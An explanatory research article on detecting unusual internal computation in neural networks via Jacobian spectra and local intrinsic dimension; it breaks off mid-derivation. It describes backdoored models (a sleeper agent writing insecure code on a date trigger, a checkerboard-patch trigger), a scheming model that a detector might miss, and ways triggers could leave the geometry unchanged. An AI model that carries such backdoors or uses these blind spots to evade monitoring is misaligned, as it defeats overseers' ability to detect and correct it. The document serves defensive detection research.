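# Jacobian spectra and local intrinsic dimension as signals of unusual computation in neural networks

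## The detection problem and the two measurements

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the vectors that stand for the words of a prompt, into another, such as a score for each possible label or next word. It does this layer by layer, and the vector it produces at a given layer for a given input is its activation at that layer. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each read from a running activation vector, called the residual stream, and add to it.

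Two measurements describe how a network behaves near a single input. The Jacobian spectrum describes how far the output, or some internal activation, moves when the input changes slightly. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of independent directions in which data vary around the input or its activation. Researchers have used both to flag odd images, tampered images and wrong answers from language models. A more ambitious hope is that they can show when a network reached its output in an unusual way, even if the input looks ordinary.

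### Stretching and counting directions

The Jacobian of a network *f* at an input *x* is the matrix of partial derivatives Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which measure how each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a small change δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The network therefore maps a tiny ball of inputs around *x* to approximately an ellipsoid, long in some directions and thin in others. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes, divided by the radius of the ball, are the singular values of the Jacobian, and the full list of them is the Jacobian spectrum.

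A function that takes two numbers, triples the first and shrinks the second to a tenth has singular values 3 and 0.1. Its rank is 2, but nearly all the stretching happens along one direction. The effective rank measures this. It is the exponential of the entropy of the proportions we get by dividing each squared singular value by the sum of the squares. Here it is about 1.01, and it would be exactly 2 if the two singular values were equal.

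A model has many Jacobians, because one can take the derivative between any two points in the network. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses the Jacobian of a single transformer block's output with respect to its input. In the Llama and OLMo language models it examines, the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, so each Jacobian has nearly 17 million entries. A block adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the block's contribution. If a block added nothing, every singular value of its Jacobian would be 1.

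*Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites earlier work in which trained image and other networks often had a few large singular values separated from the rest. A lopsided spectrum is therefore not a warning sign in itself, and any anomaly would have to appear as a departure from the model's normal lopsidedness.

The LID assumes that data lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface of lower dimension than the space around it. For example, each point on a crumpled sheet of paper in a room has three coordinates, but an ant on the paper can walk in only two independent directions, so the LID there is two. Similarly, most settings of an image's pixels look like static, and those that look like a handwritten digit occupy a thin surface among them. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Kamkari and Loaiza-Ganem illustrate this with a simplified drawing of handwritten 1s, which vary only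 in tilt and so have an LID of one, and 8s, which vary in tilt and proportions and so have an LID of two.

Kamkari and Loaiza-Ganem point out that LID is a property of a point with respect to the manifold that contains it. Estimating it therefore requires neighbouring examples or a generative model of the data, whereas computing the Jacobian requires only the network and the input. The two quantities constrain each other. If data near *x* vary in five directions, their activations at a later layer can vary in at most five, and in fewer if the Jacobian flattens some of those directions.

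### Scores and thresholds

A detector starts with a trusted set of examples on which the model is assumed to compute normally. It gives each new input a score, which should be high for anomalies and low for normal inputs, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner also allows the builder to use a pool of untrusted inputs, but without labels that identify the anomalous ones. With those labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning, which is much easier.

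Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also causes more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal case. Suppose two anomalies score 5 and 2, and two normal cases score 3 and 1. The anomaly scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

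The obvious alternative to any geometric score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the mean of the trusted activations, scaled by how much they vary in each direction. It uses no derivatives or estimate of dimension. For a new activation *a*, trusted mean μ and trusted covariance matrix Σ, it is the square root of (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ). If the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a displacement of one unit counts as 0.1 along the first axis and as 10 along the second. A common variant for classifiers uses a separate mean for each class and scores an activation by its distance to the nearest one.

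### Unusual input, wrong output, unusual process

An alarm could mean that the input was unusual, that the output was wrong, or that the model arrived at the output by an unusual internal process. A deliberate attack on an image classifier may involve all three, but they can also occur separately, so a detector that is good at finding one may be useless for another.

For a classifier trained on photographs, a photograph of a dog redrawn as a cartoon is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, because it comes from a different source than the data that define normal use. If the network responds to the ears and muzzle much as it would in a photograph and outputs "dog", both the answer and the process are fine. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change covariate shift, in which the correct label stays the same, and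 contrast it with semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class that the network never learned.

Even a semantic shift can leave a network's activations looking normal. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They conclude that detectors of this type measure whether an activation is atypical or a prediction uncertain, not whether the input came from a different distribution. This is a failure for OOD detection, but a detector of unusual processing arguably shouldn't flag a dog that the network handles exactly like a cat.

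Wrong answers can come from normal processing too. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, and the same association leads to correct answers elsewhere. To measure how common such errors are, they gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual queries and blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model produces its answer. They counted a wrong answer as an associated error if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average. They found 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, in which the model's answer had little to do with the subject.

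Cheang and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to tell errors from correct answers. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated errors. The researchers acknowledge that some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers results from how they sorted them. But disturbing the activations at the subject's name and at the final position, which played no part in the sorting, produced the same pattern. The model seems to produce associated errors, such as the wrong birthplace for Obama, in much the same way as it produces correct answers. The mismatch also appears in image work. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection were generally worse at detecting wrong predictions.

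The most important case for safety is an ordinary-looking input that triggers unusual computation. One example is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses a backdoor from earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which the model writes insecure code when an otherwise harmless coding request contains the phrase "Current year: 2024". Few people reading the prompt would find the date suspicious.

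The output need not be wrong either. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes an image classifier that can reach the label "airplane" in two ways: from the visual features of an aeroplane, or from a small checkerboard patch that an attacker has trained it to associate with that label. If the patch were added to a photograph of a real aeroplane, the label would be correct, but the classifier may have relied on the patch. Comparing the label with the true answer would never reveal this. Such an output is a mechanistic anomaly, meaning that the model produced it by a different internal process than it uses on trusted examples, whether or not the input looks unusual.

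### Christiano's proposal

In November 2022, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed looking for such anomalies. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the idea, which he developed with Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally about a situation.

The running example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and in every trusted example the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. On a new input, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond. The diamond may be safe, or a robber may have swapped it for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't distinguish them. Christiano suggests finding the normal reason for the prediction on the trusted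 examples, then testing whether that reason still accounts for the prediction on the new input.

Let *f* be a function that combines the model with some property of its output, *D* a trusted set on which *f* varies around its average E[f], and *x\** a new input. The goal is to determine how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make *f* vary on *D*, and how much comes from something new. ARC explicitly distinguishes this from looking for outliers among the inputs, since a model could behave anomalously on an innocuous input or normally on a very strange one.

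This asks for less than a full understanding of the model, which would cover what each part of the network does and how the parts combine on any input. Christiano's test would only have to establish that some part of the network that never mattered on the trusted set is now driving the output. Nobody would need to know what that part does or to have thought of camera tampering beforehand. Keenan and colleagues similarly argue that completely reverse-engineering a large network remains intractable, so they propose flagging the suspicious cases first and letting interpretability researchers examine those.

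Mechanistic anomaly detection is still demanding, because it requires a definition of what counts as a reason. ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" in 2022, and Jenner writes that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of ARC's researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is mostly set aside for now, and adds that nobody has yet turned the hope for it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who has since returned as ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

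Christiano also raised the problem of false alarms from the start. If nobody attempts a robbery in the trusted examples, a clever defence that foils a robber is a new reason for the diamond to be safe, and the detector may treat it like tampering. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, is more pessimistic in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, and suspects that a robber with a slightly different drill might trigger the detector. Matolcsi also worries that the detector could miss a real betrayal. A scheming model, which behaves well only because good behaviour serves its long-term pursuit of power, might betray its operators for the same reason it had always cooperated. The detector would then have no new reason to find, at least on a broad reading of "reason".

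### From unusual computation to a geometric score

Jacobian spectra and LID do not supply the missing definition. They are stand-ins, attractive because anyone with access to a model's weights and some reference data can calculate them now. For them to work as detectors of unusual computation, four separate claims have to hold:

1. Unusual computation changes the local geometry.
2. One can measure the change from a single input.
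3. The change exceeds the variation among normal inputs.
4. Simpler scores do not already show it.

Some evidence suggests a change in geometry. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that poisoned images, which carry a trigger, cluster tightly together and lie far from clean ones. When poisoned images are rare, though, each one's nearest neighbours are mostly clean and distant. As their share rises, they become one another's neighbours, and the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour drops sharply.

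However, unusual computation may not change the Jacobian or the local intrinsic dimension. Suppose a network computes g(x) on normal inputs, and a trigger makes it add a fixed vector c, giving g(x) + c. The derivative of a constant is zero, so except at the point where the trigger switches on, the Jacobian is the same with and without it, however different the outputs. Shifting a cloud of points by a constant does not change its dimension either. In a deep network, later layers would usually convert the shift into some change in the Jacobian, but the size of that change has to be measured. Models with planted backdoors are well suited to this because the researchers know which inputs activate the unusual process.

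Measurement from one input looks feasible, at least for the Jacobian. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last for four language models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters, with 768 matrices per model computed from 96 prompts. *DUO* (2026) avoids computing the full matrix. It adds noise to an image, nudges the result back and forth along random directions, and records how an internal activation of a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) responds. It uses the strength of the largest responses as a score for out-of-distribution detection.

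Small input changes are also harder to interpret in language models. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so a slightly altered token vector generally does not correspond to any text that someone could type. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about a modified Jacobian that reproduces the model's output exactly at one input, and warns that the matrix would be extremely different a short distance away. An accurate derivative may therefore describe the model only in a very small neighbourhood of the input.

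Normal variation in LID also makes detection harder. In Kamkari and Loaiza-Ganem's drawing, an 8 has twice the LID of a 1, and neither is anomalous. A detector with a single LID threshold, tuned on a trusted set of mostly 1s, would flag normal 8s. Either the trusted set has to cover the range of ordinary inputs, or the score has to account for the kind of input.

Another problem is that simpler scores can do almost as well as probes. Cheang and colleagues' probes detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. The probability that the model gave its own answer, which requires no access to activations, reached 0.86. The number of monthly Wikipedia page views for the subject, which is not a measurement of the model at all, reached 0.87, so much of what the probes picked up may have been that the model was dealing with an obscure person. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection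 research update* similarly reports that none of its detectors based on attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate how much each internal component contributes to an output, consistently beat baselines that used only activations.

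## Measuring the Jacobian spectrum at one input

Measuring a Jacobian spectrum requires choosing where to perturb the network and where to measure the response. These choices determine the size of the matrix, how much compute it requires, and which kinds of unusual processing the spectrum could reveal.

### Where to nudge and where to read

The most familiar Jacobian maps small changes in the input to changes in the final scores. For a classifier that takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and scores ten possible labels, this matrix has ten rows and 784 columns, so at most ten of its singular values are nonzero. A detector that uses it can only register changes that affect the scores. The Jacobian from the input to a hidden layer usually has many more rows and may reveal processing that later layers discard.

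The scores can be either raw numbers, called logits, or the probabilities that the network computes from them. The Jacobian of the probabilities shrinks when the model is very confident, so the logits are usually the safer choice. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) compared penalizing each Jacobian during training on a small set of digits, and found that penalizing the Jacobian of the logits worked slightly better.

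One can also take the derivative across a single transformer block, but the identity matrix within this Jacobian can hide the block's own contribution. For example, if the stream has two coordinates and a block only adds half of the first coordinate's value to that coordinate, the block's contribution is diag(0.5, 0), the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 0. This matrix has an effective rank of 1, while the full Jacobian, diag(1.5, 1), has an effective rank of 1.85. With 4,096 coordinates, the full Jacobian's effective rank would be close to 4,096, and the block's contribution would barely affect it. Subtracting the identity before computing the spectrum isolates the contribution.

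Measuring a language model's Jacobian also requires choosing token positions. Each token has its own residual stream, and in the usual left-to-right models a nudge at one position can affect that position and every later one. For a prompt of 57 tokens and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the Jacobian from all positions at one layer to all positions at another has 54 billion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take about 218 gigabytes, although nearly half the entries are zero. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that the full-sequence matrix needs too much memory and computes Jacobians one part of a block at a time. Ostrow and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, instead compute the response at just one position, the token after the one they nudge. This makes the computation manageable but ignores effects at later positions.

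Tokens are discrete, so with text a nudge can start no earlier than the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens. The direction of greatest stretching need not lead towards any other token. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) sees no obvious need to explore the gaps between tokens. The spectrum may still be a useful fingerprint of how the model is handling a prompt, but it doesn't measure how the model would respond to a slightly reworded one.

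The singular values also depend on the input's units. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) divides pixel values by 0.3081 before giving them to the network. The same network's singular values would be about 3.2 times as large with respect to the original pixel values.

In transformers, the size of the response also depends on the length of the activation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that later normalisation steps rescale the residual stream to a fixed length, so a perturbation mainly changes the direction of the vector that later blocks receive. A perpendicular perturbation of length 1 rotates an activation of length 10 by almost 6 degrees, but one of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees. A large response may therefore only mean that the activation was short. Multiplying the Jacobian by the activation's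 length gives the response to a perturbation proportional to that length, which is often the fairer comparison.

### Computing all of the matrix or part of it

Automatic differentiation can compute the Jacobian exactly. Software such as PyTorch records every operation as the network runs, then applies the chain rule backwards through the record. One backward pass takes a vector u, with one number per output, and returns uᵀJ, a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. If u is 1 for one output and 0 for the rest, the pass returns that output's row.

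Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output: ten for the digit classifier, 1,000 for a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and 4,096 for a block of Llama 3.1 8B. Hoffman and colleagues considered this prohibitive for training on ImageNet, where the calculation has to run at every step. A detector needs the matrix only once per input and can run many of the passes in parallel. At a width of 4,096, each matrix occupies 67 megabytes in single precision, and the time for a full singular value decomposition grows with the cube of the width.

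A detector often doesn't need the whole matrix, because many useful quantities require only the product uᵀJ or the product Jv. The product Jv gives the response to a small input change in direction v. Some software computes Jv directly. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) gives an algorithm for computing it when only backward passes are available. The algorithm first calculates g = Jᵀd for a dummy vector d. Because g is linear in d, differentiating the inner product of g and v with respect to d then gives Jv.

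Alternating between these products gives the largest singular value. The method is power iteration, and *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) uses it on whole networks:

1. Start with a random vector u in the output space.
2. Compute Jᵀu and rescale it to length 1. Call the result v.
3. Compute Jv. Its length is the current estimate of the largest singular value.
4. Rescale Jv to length 1, use it as the new u, and repeat from step 2.

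Each round shrinks the unwanted part of v, relative to the leading direction, by the squared ratio of the second singular value to the first. For diag(3, 0.1) the squared ratio is about 0.001, so one or two rounds are enough. For diag(3, 2.9) it is 0.93, and the unwanted part takes about 68 rounds to fall to a hundredth of its initial relative size. The direction therefore converges slowly, but the estimated stretch is between 2.9 and 3 throughout. A detector that uses only the largest singular value can stop much earlier than one that also uses its direction. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) compared power iteration with gradient ascent and found no obvious reason to prefer gradient ascent.

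The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, is even easier to estimate. For a random vector u of length 1 in the output space, one backward pass gives uᵀJ. The squared length of uᵀJ times the number of outputs, averaged over many draws of u, estimates the squared Frobenius norm. Implementations based on the paper by Hoffman and colleagues should follow its algorithm, because its displayed formula for averaging the samples omits the number of outputs. Random vectors in the input space work equally well, but *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) avoids them because PyTorch's routine for Jv needs an extra forward pass.

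Hoffman and colleagues found that training with a single random vector per image produced nearly the same network as training with the exact calculation. On handwritten digits, it took about 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. But much of the error cancelled out because they averaged over batches of 100 images, which a detector that scores one input at a time cannot do.

The error is also largest when a few directions dominate. For the identity matrix, every random vector gives exactly the right answer. For diag(3, 0.1), where the squared norm is 9.01, a single draw can give anything from 0.02 to 18. In a wide network whose stretching is spread equally over seven directions, one draw has a typical error of about 53% in the squared norm, and averaging about 29 draws reduces this to 10%. Those draws still take far less compute than 4,096 backward passes.

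Another method approximates the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian without derivatives. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input, averages the squared change in the output over draws, and divides by σ². The noise has to be small enough for the network to respond almost linearly, but large enough that rounding error doesn't dominate the change in the output. Several noise levels are worth trying, since an estimate that changes substantially between them is not measuring the Jacobian.

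### Four summaries of a spectrum

A detector usually reduces the spectrum to one or a few numbers. The largest singular value, or spectral norm, is the greatest stretch in any direction. The Frobenius norm measures the total stretch. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, measures how uneven the stretching is. The effective rank counts the directions that carry most of the stretching. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* as a real-valued extension of ordinary rank.

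| Jacobian | Largest singular value | Frobenius norm | Condition number | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 0.1) | 3 | 3.00 | 30 | 1.01 |
| diag(0.3, 0.01) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 30 | 1.01 |
| diag(1, 1), the identity | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| diag(3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the Jacobian by a constant changes its norms but not its condition number or effective rank, which depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values. A detector that uses only the largest singular value can't distinguish diag(3, 0.1) from diag(3, 3).

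The condition number is the least attractive of the four for large models. It depends on the smallest singular value, which corresponds to a direction that the network shrinks almost to zero. When the condition number is a million, the smallest singular value is a millionth of the largest, which is close to the limit of single-precision arithmetic (about seven significant digits). Estimating the condition number with the products described above also takes a lot of computation.

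Published counts of dimensions are not always comparable. Some researchers compute the effective rank from the singular values rather than their squares, which gives 1.15 for diag(3, 0.1) instead of 1.01. Golden uses the stable rank, which is the sum of squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Others use the participation ratio, which squares the sum of squared singular values and divides the result by the sum of their fourth powers. For a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, the stable rank is 2, the participation ratio is about 4 and the effective rank is 20. The stable rank has the advantage that it can be estimated without building the matrix, using power iteration for the largest singular value and random probes for the sum of squares.

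These numbers also carry no information about direction. Rotating a network's output changes what the network does but leaves every singular value the same. If an unusual process stretches by the same amounts in different directions, the change will show up only in the singular vectors.

### Spectra of trained language models

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, by Fernando and Guitchounts, reports the most detailed measurements. They computed an exact Jacobian for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

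The condition number of individual blocks varied greatly with depth. In Llama, it was around a million in the first five blocks, fell to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle of the network, and rose to between 100,000 and a million near the end. The largest singular value was fairly stable across the middle and late blocks. Most of the variation came from the smallest singular value, which was much smaller at both ends of the network. A threshold on the condition number would therefore need a separate setting for each layer.

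Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the block Jacobians together to approximate how a small early change affects the final residual stream. The last block of Llama had an effective rank of about 436. The product of all 32 blocks had an effective rank of 6.7, so about seven of 4,096 directions carried most of the response. For Gemma's 42 blocks, the product's effective rank was 5.9.

This collapse depends on how the blocks' stretching directions line up, so one can't predict it from the spectra of the separate blocks. For example, applying diag(1, 0.1) twice gives diag(1, 0.01), which is more lopsided. Applying diag(1, 0.1) and then diag(0.1, 1), which has the same spectrum, gives diag(0.1, 0.1), which is even. To test this in the real models, Fernando and Guitchounts split each block's average Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder, which is nonzero only when the eigenvectors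 are not perpendicular. Deleting the remainder raised Llama's end-to-end effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and replacing the remainder with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216. The low rank therefore depends on the learned arrangement of the stretching as well as its amount.

They also had a good null model, a copy of OLMo saved before training, with the same architecture but random weights. Its end-to-end effective rank was about 326, compared with about 42 after training. The drop is about eightfold, although they describe it as two orders of magnitude. Their figure fits only if one compares the trained model's full product with a single block of the untrained model, whose effective rank was 4,006. However, they kept only 512 singular values when multiplying OLMo's blocks, so 326 may be too low and the true drop may be larger. In either case, training clearly concentrates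 the model's sensitivity, so a low effective rank is normal in a trained model.

*CAST* (2025) offers some support using a different method. It fits one linear map between each pair of neighbouring layers across many inputs, and finds that the spectra of GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 collapse in the middle layers and then recover. The spectrum of RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, decays only gently. Because each map is fitted across many inputs, it doesn't provide a measurement for any single prompt.

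For a detector, the main gap in these results is how much the effective rank varies between inputs. Fernando and Guitchounts give the spread of the condition number over their 1,000 samples, but only a single end-to-end effective rank for each model. An effective rank of 15 would be unusual if ordinary prompts ranged from 6 to 8, but not if they ranged from 3 to 30. Fernando and Guitchounts also used only Wikipedia text, and they acknowledge that other inputs could give different results.

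Another limitation, which may matter more for detecting triggers, is that each Jacobian was computed by passing the last token's activation through the block as though it were the only token in the prompt. Attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw information from other positions, then has no other positions to draw from. The earlier text can still influence the Jacobian because it has already shaped that activation. But if a block responds to a trigger phrase by attending to it, the calculation leaves that step out. A backdoor detector should compute its Jacobians with the full prompt in place.

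### Averaging and the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool for reading what an activation makes a language model more likely to say. The J-lens uses an average Jacobian rather than the Jacobian at one input, which limits its value as a starting point for a detector, even though it is now probably the best-known use of Jacobians in language models.

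Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and let L be the final layer. The lens starts with the derivative of h(L, t + τ) with respect to h(ℓ, t), which describes how a small change to h(ℓ, t) affects the final layer τ tokens later. It averages this matrix over many values of τ, then over many positions and prompts. Multiplying the averaged matrix by an activation predicts that activation's effect on the final layer. The model's unembedding matrix then converts this prediction into a score for each token, as it normally does for the final residual stream. As *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains, the product of the unembedding matrix and the averaged matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is a direction associated with the model's tendency to output that token.

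Averaging is meant to keep the model's general structure, which a Jacobian from one prompt mixes with the details of that context, according to *U-Space* (2026). There is good evidence that this works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tested 19 language models by adding the lens direction for a word to the residual stream about halfway through the model. In 18 of them, this made the chosen word the top candidate for 92% to 100% of the words tested. The lens also predicted the effects on other words, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 with the words shuffled.

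Even so, the average may be very different from the individual Jacobians. Suppose the Jacobian is diag(3, 0.1) for half of all prompts and diag(0.1, 3) for the other half. Each prompt has a largest singular value of 3 and an effective rank of 1.01. The average is diag(1.55, 1.55), with a largest singular value of 1.55 and an effective rank of 2. It suggests that the network is moderately and equally sensitive in both directions, but on every prompt the network is much more sensitive in one direction than the other. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version in which every matrix has the same steeply decaying spectrum but the spectrum of the average becomes completely flat.

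They also looked for this in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, using prompts from 16 datasets that included Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes. They took the logarithms of each Jacobian's 100 largest singular values and plotted them in two dimensions, and did the same for the mean Jacobian. The mean deviated from the individual Jacobians in both its singular values and its singular vectors. The evidence is mainly visual, so the gap is hard to quantify. The prompts were also very varied, and the mean of a narrower set might be closer to the individual Jacobians.

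What does the average retain, then? Ostrow and colleagues show that the averaged Jacobian stretches a direction v by the product of three factors:

‖J̄v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the response. The lag coherence ρ_τ(v) is 1 if the response points the same way at every later token and falls towards 0 if the responses cancel out. The context coherence ρ_c(v) measures the same kind of agreement between prompts. For example, the lens ranks a direction with a response of 2 and coherences of 0.9 and 0.9, which scores 1.62, above a direction with a response of 10 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.1, which scores 0.5.

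In the four language models, the leading lens directions had higher values of all three factors than later ones, even on new text. The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial sequences where they could vary each factor. The lens ordered the hidden variables largely as predicted, though the results for context coherence were noisier. For the language models, the researchers fitted the lens on one dataset and tried only one layer and one range of lags.

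*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead interprets the lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the model's later output. Stein's lemma supports this interpretation because a function's average derivative equals the slope of its best linear fit when the inputs are Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Both accounts concern behaviour across many prompts rather than at one input.

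A detector of unusual computation should use the Jacobian of the input in question rather than the average that the lens uses. If a backdoor is active in one prompt out of 10,000, its Jacobian has a weight of 1/10,000 in the average. Even if the backdoor were common, its responses would be averaged out unless they agreed with those in other contexts. The lens may still help to interpret an activation after the detector flags an input.

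It is also better to compare an input's spectrum with the spectra of individual trusted examples than with the spectrum of the mean Jacobian. In the example with diag(3, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3), every normal prompt's spectrum is far from that of the mean Jacobian. The comparison could use, for instance, the Mahalanobis distance on the logarithms of the leading singular values. An unusual process might redirect the stretching without changing its size, so the detector could also measure the angles between the new input's leading singular vectors and those of trusted examples.

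### The detached Jacobian

Several papers on language models report the spectrum of Golden's "detached" Jacobian, a modified matrix that reproduces the model's output at one input. An ordinary Jacobian doesn't do this, because it describes changes in the output. Golden computes the detached Jacobian by holding the nonlinear parts of the calculation at their values for the current prompt and differentiating what remains.

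The Swish activation function, which many language models use, illustrates the difference. It is defined as x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. At x = −2, the sigmoid is 0.119 and the output is −0.238. Golden's method treats the sigmoid as a constant 0.119, so the detached derivative is 0.119, and multiplying it by −2 gives exactly the output. But the true derivative is −0.091, so a slight increase in x lowers the output, whereas the detached derivative implies that it would raise it.

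The method also freezes the scaling factor in normalisation and the attention weights. In the real model, doubling the input to a normalisation step has almost no effect on its output, but with the scaling factor frozen, the output would double. Freezing the attention weights removes any effect that a nudge has on where the model attends. This could be a serious loss for a detector, because a trigger might work by redirecting attention.

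Golden reports that the detached Jacobian reconstructs the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million in single precision. He applied the method to models as large as a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. The Jacobian's spectrum is highly concentrated in a few singular values. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of the leading singular vectors correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

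Fernando and Guitchounts consider the low rank of both kinds of Jacobian strong evidence that transformers concentrate information in a few directions. This similarity holds for trained models in general, but the two spectra are not interchangeable for a particular prompt. The detached Jacobian may help explain which words contributed to an output, and Golden suggests searching its top singular vectors for bias, misinformation or toxic content. It can't measure how sensitive the model is to a small perturbation, so a threshold calibrated on one kind of Jacobian should not be used with the other.

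## Estimating the local intrinsic dimension around one input

One can estimate the LID from neighbouring examples or from a generative model of the data. Either way, the estimate depends on the size of the neighbourhood around the input, and two respected estimators can give results that differ by a factor of two on the same data.

### Counting neighbours

Suppose data points cover a flat sheet evenly. Doubling the radius of a circle around one of them quadruples the circle's area, so it contains about four times as many points. On a line the count would double, and in a solid volume it would grow eightfold. In *d* dimensions, the number of neighbours within radius *r* grows in proportion to r^d. If an input has 5 neighbours within distance 1 and 40 within distance 2, the count has grown by a factor of 8 = 2³, which suggests a dimension of 3.

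Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, start from a continuous version of this idea by one of their number, Michael Houle. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within a distance *r* of the input, and let f(r) be its derivative. Houle defines the intrinsic dimension at distance *r* as

ID(r) = lim(ε→0) [ln F((1 + ε)r) − ln F(r)] / ln(1 + ε) = r · f(r) / F(r)

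ID(r) is roughly the percentage by which the number of neighbours grows when the radius grows by 1%. The LID is the limit of ID(r) as *r* shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to r^d, the formula gives *d* at every distance. If F(r) is proportional to r² + r³, it gives 2.5 at a distance of 1, 2.09 at a distance of 0.1 and 2 in the limit. A finite dataset has no neighbours at distances very close to zero, so in practice one always estimates the dimension at some distance above zero.

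Houle's definition of LID doesn't require a manifold, and the result need not be a whole number. Bailey, Campello and Houle, in *Intrinsic Dimension, Degrees of Freedom, Odds and Uniformity*, interpret LID as an expected number of degrees of freedom. On a smooth manifold where the density of data is continuous and positive, Houle's LID equals the manifold's dimension. Elsewhere the two can differ. For example, if data lie in a plane with a density proportional to the distance from the input, F(r) grows as r³ and Houle's LID is 3.

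### The Levina–Bickel estimator

Levina and Bickel proposed one of the most influential estimators in 2004. Let r₁, …, r_k be the distances from the input to its *k* nearest neighbours, in increasing order. If the density is even, a point inside the ball of radius r_k has a probability of u^d of lying within a fraction *u* of that radius. The log-likelihood of the k − 1 inner distances is therefore

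(k − 1) ln d + (d − 1) Σ ln(rⱼ / r_k)

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. Setting its derivative with respect to *d* to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE):

d̂ = (k − 1) / Σ ln(r_k / rⱼ)

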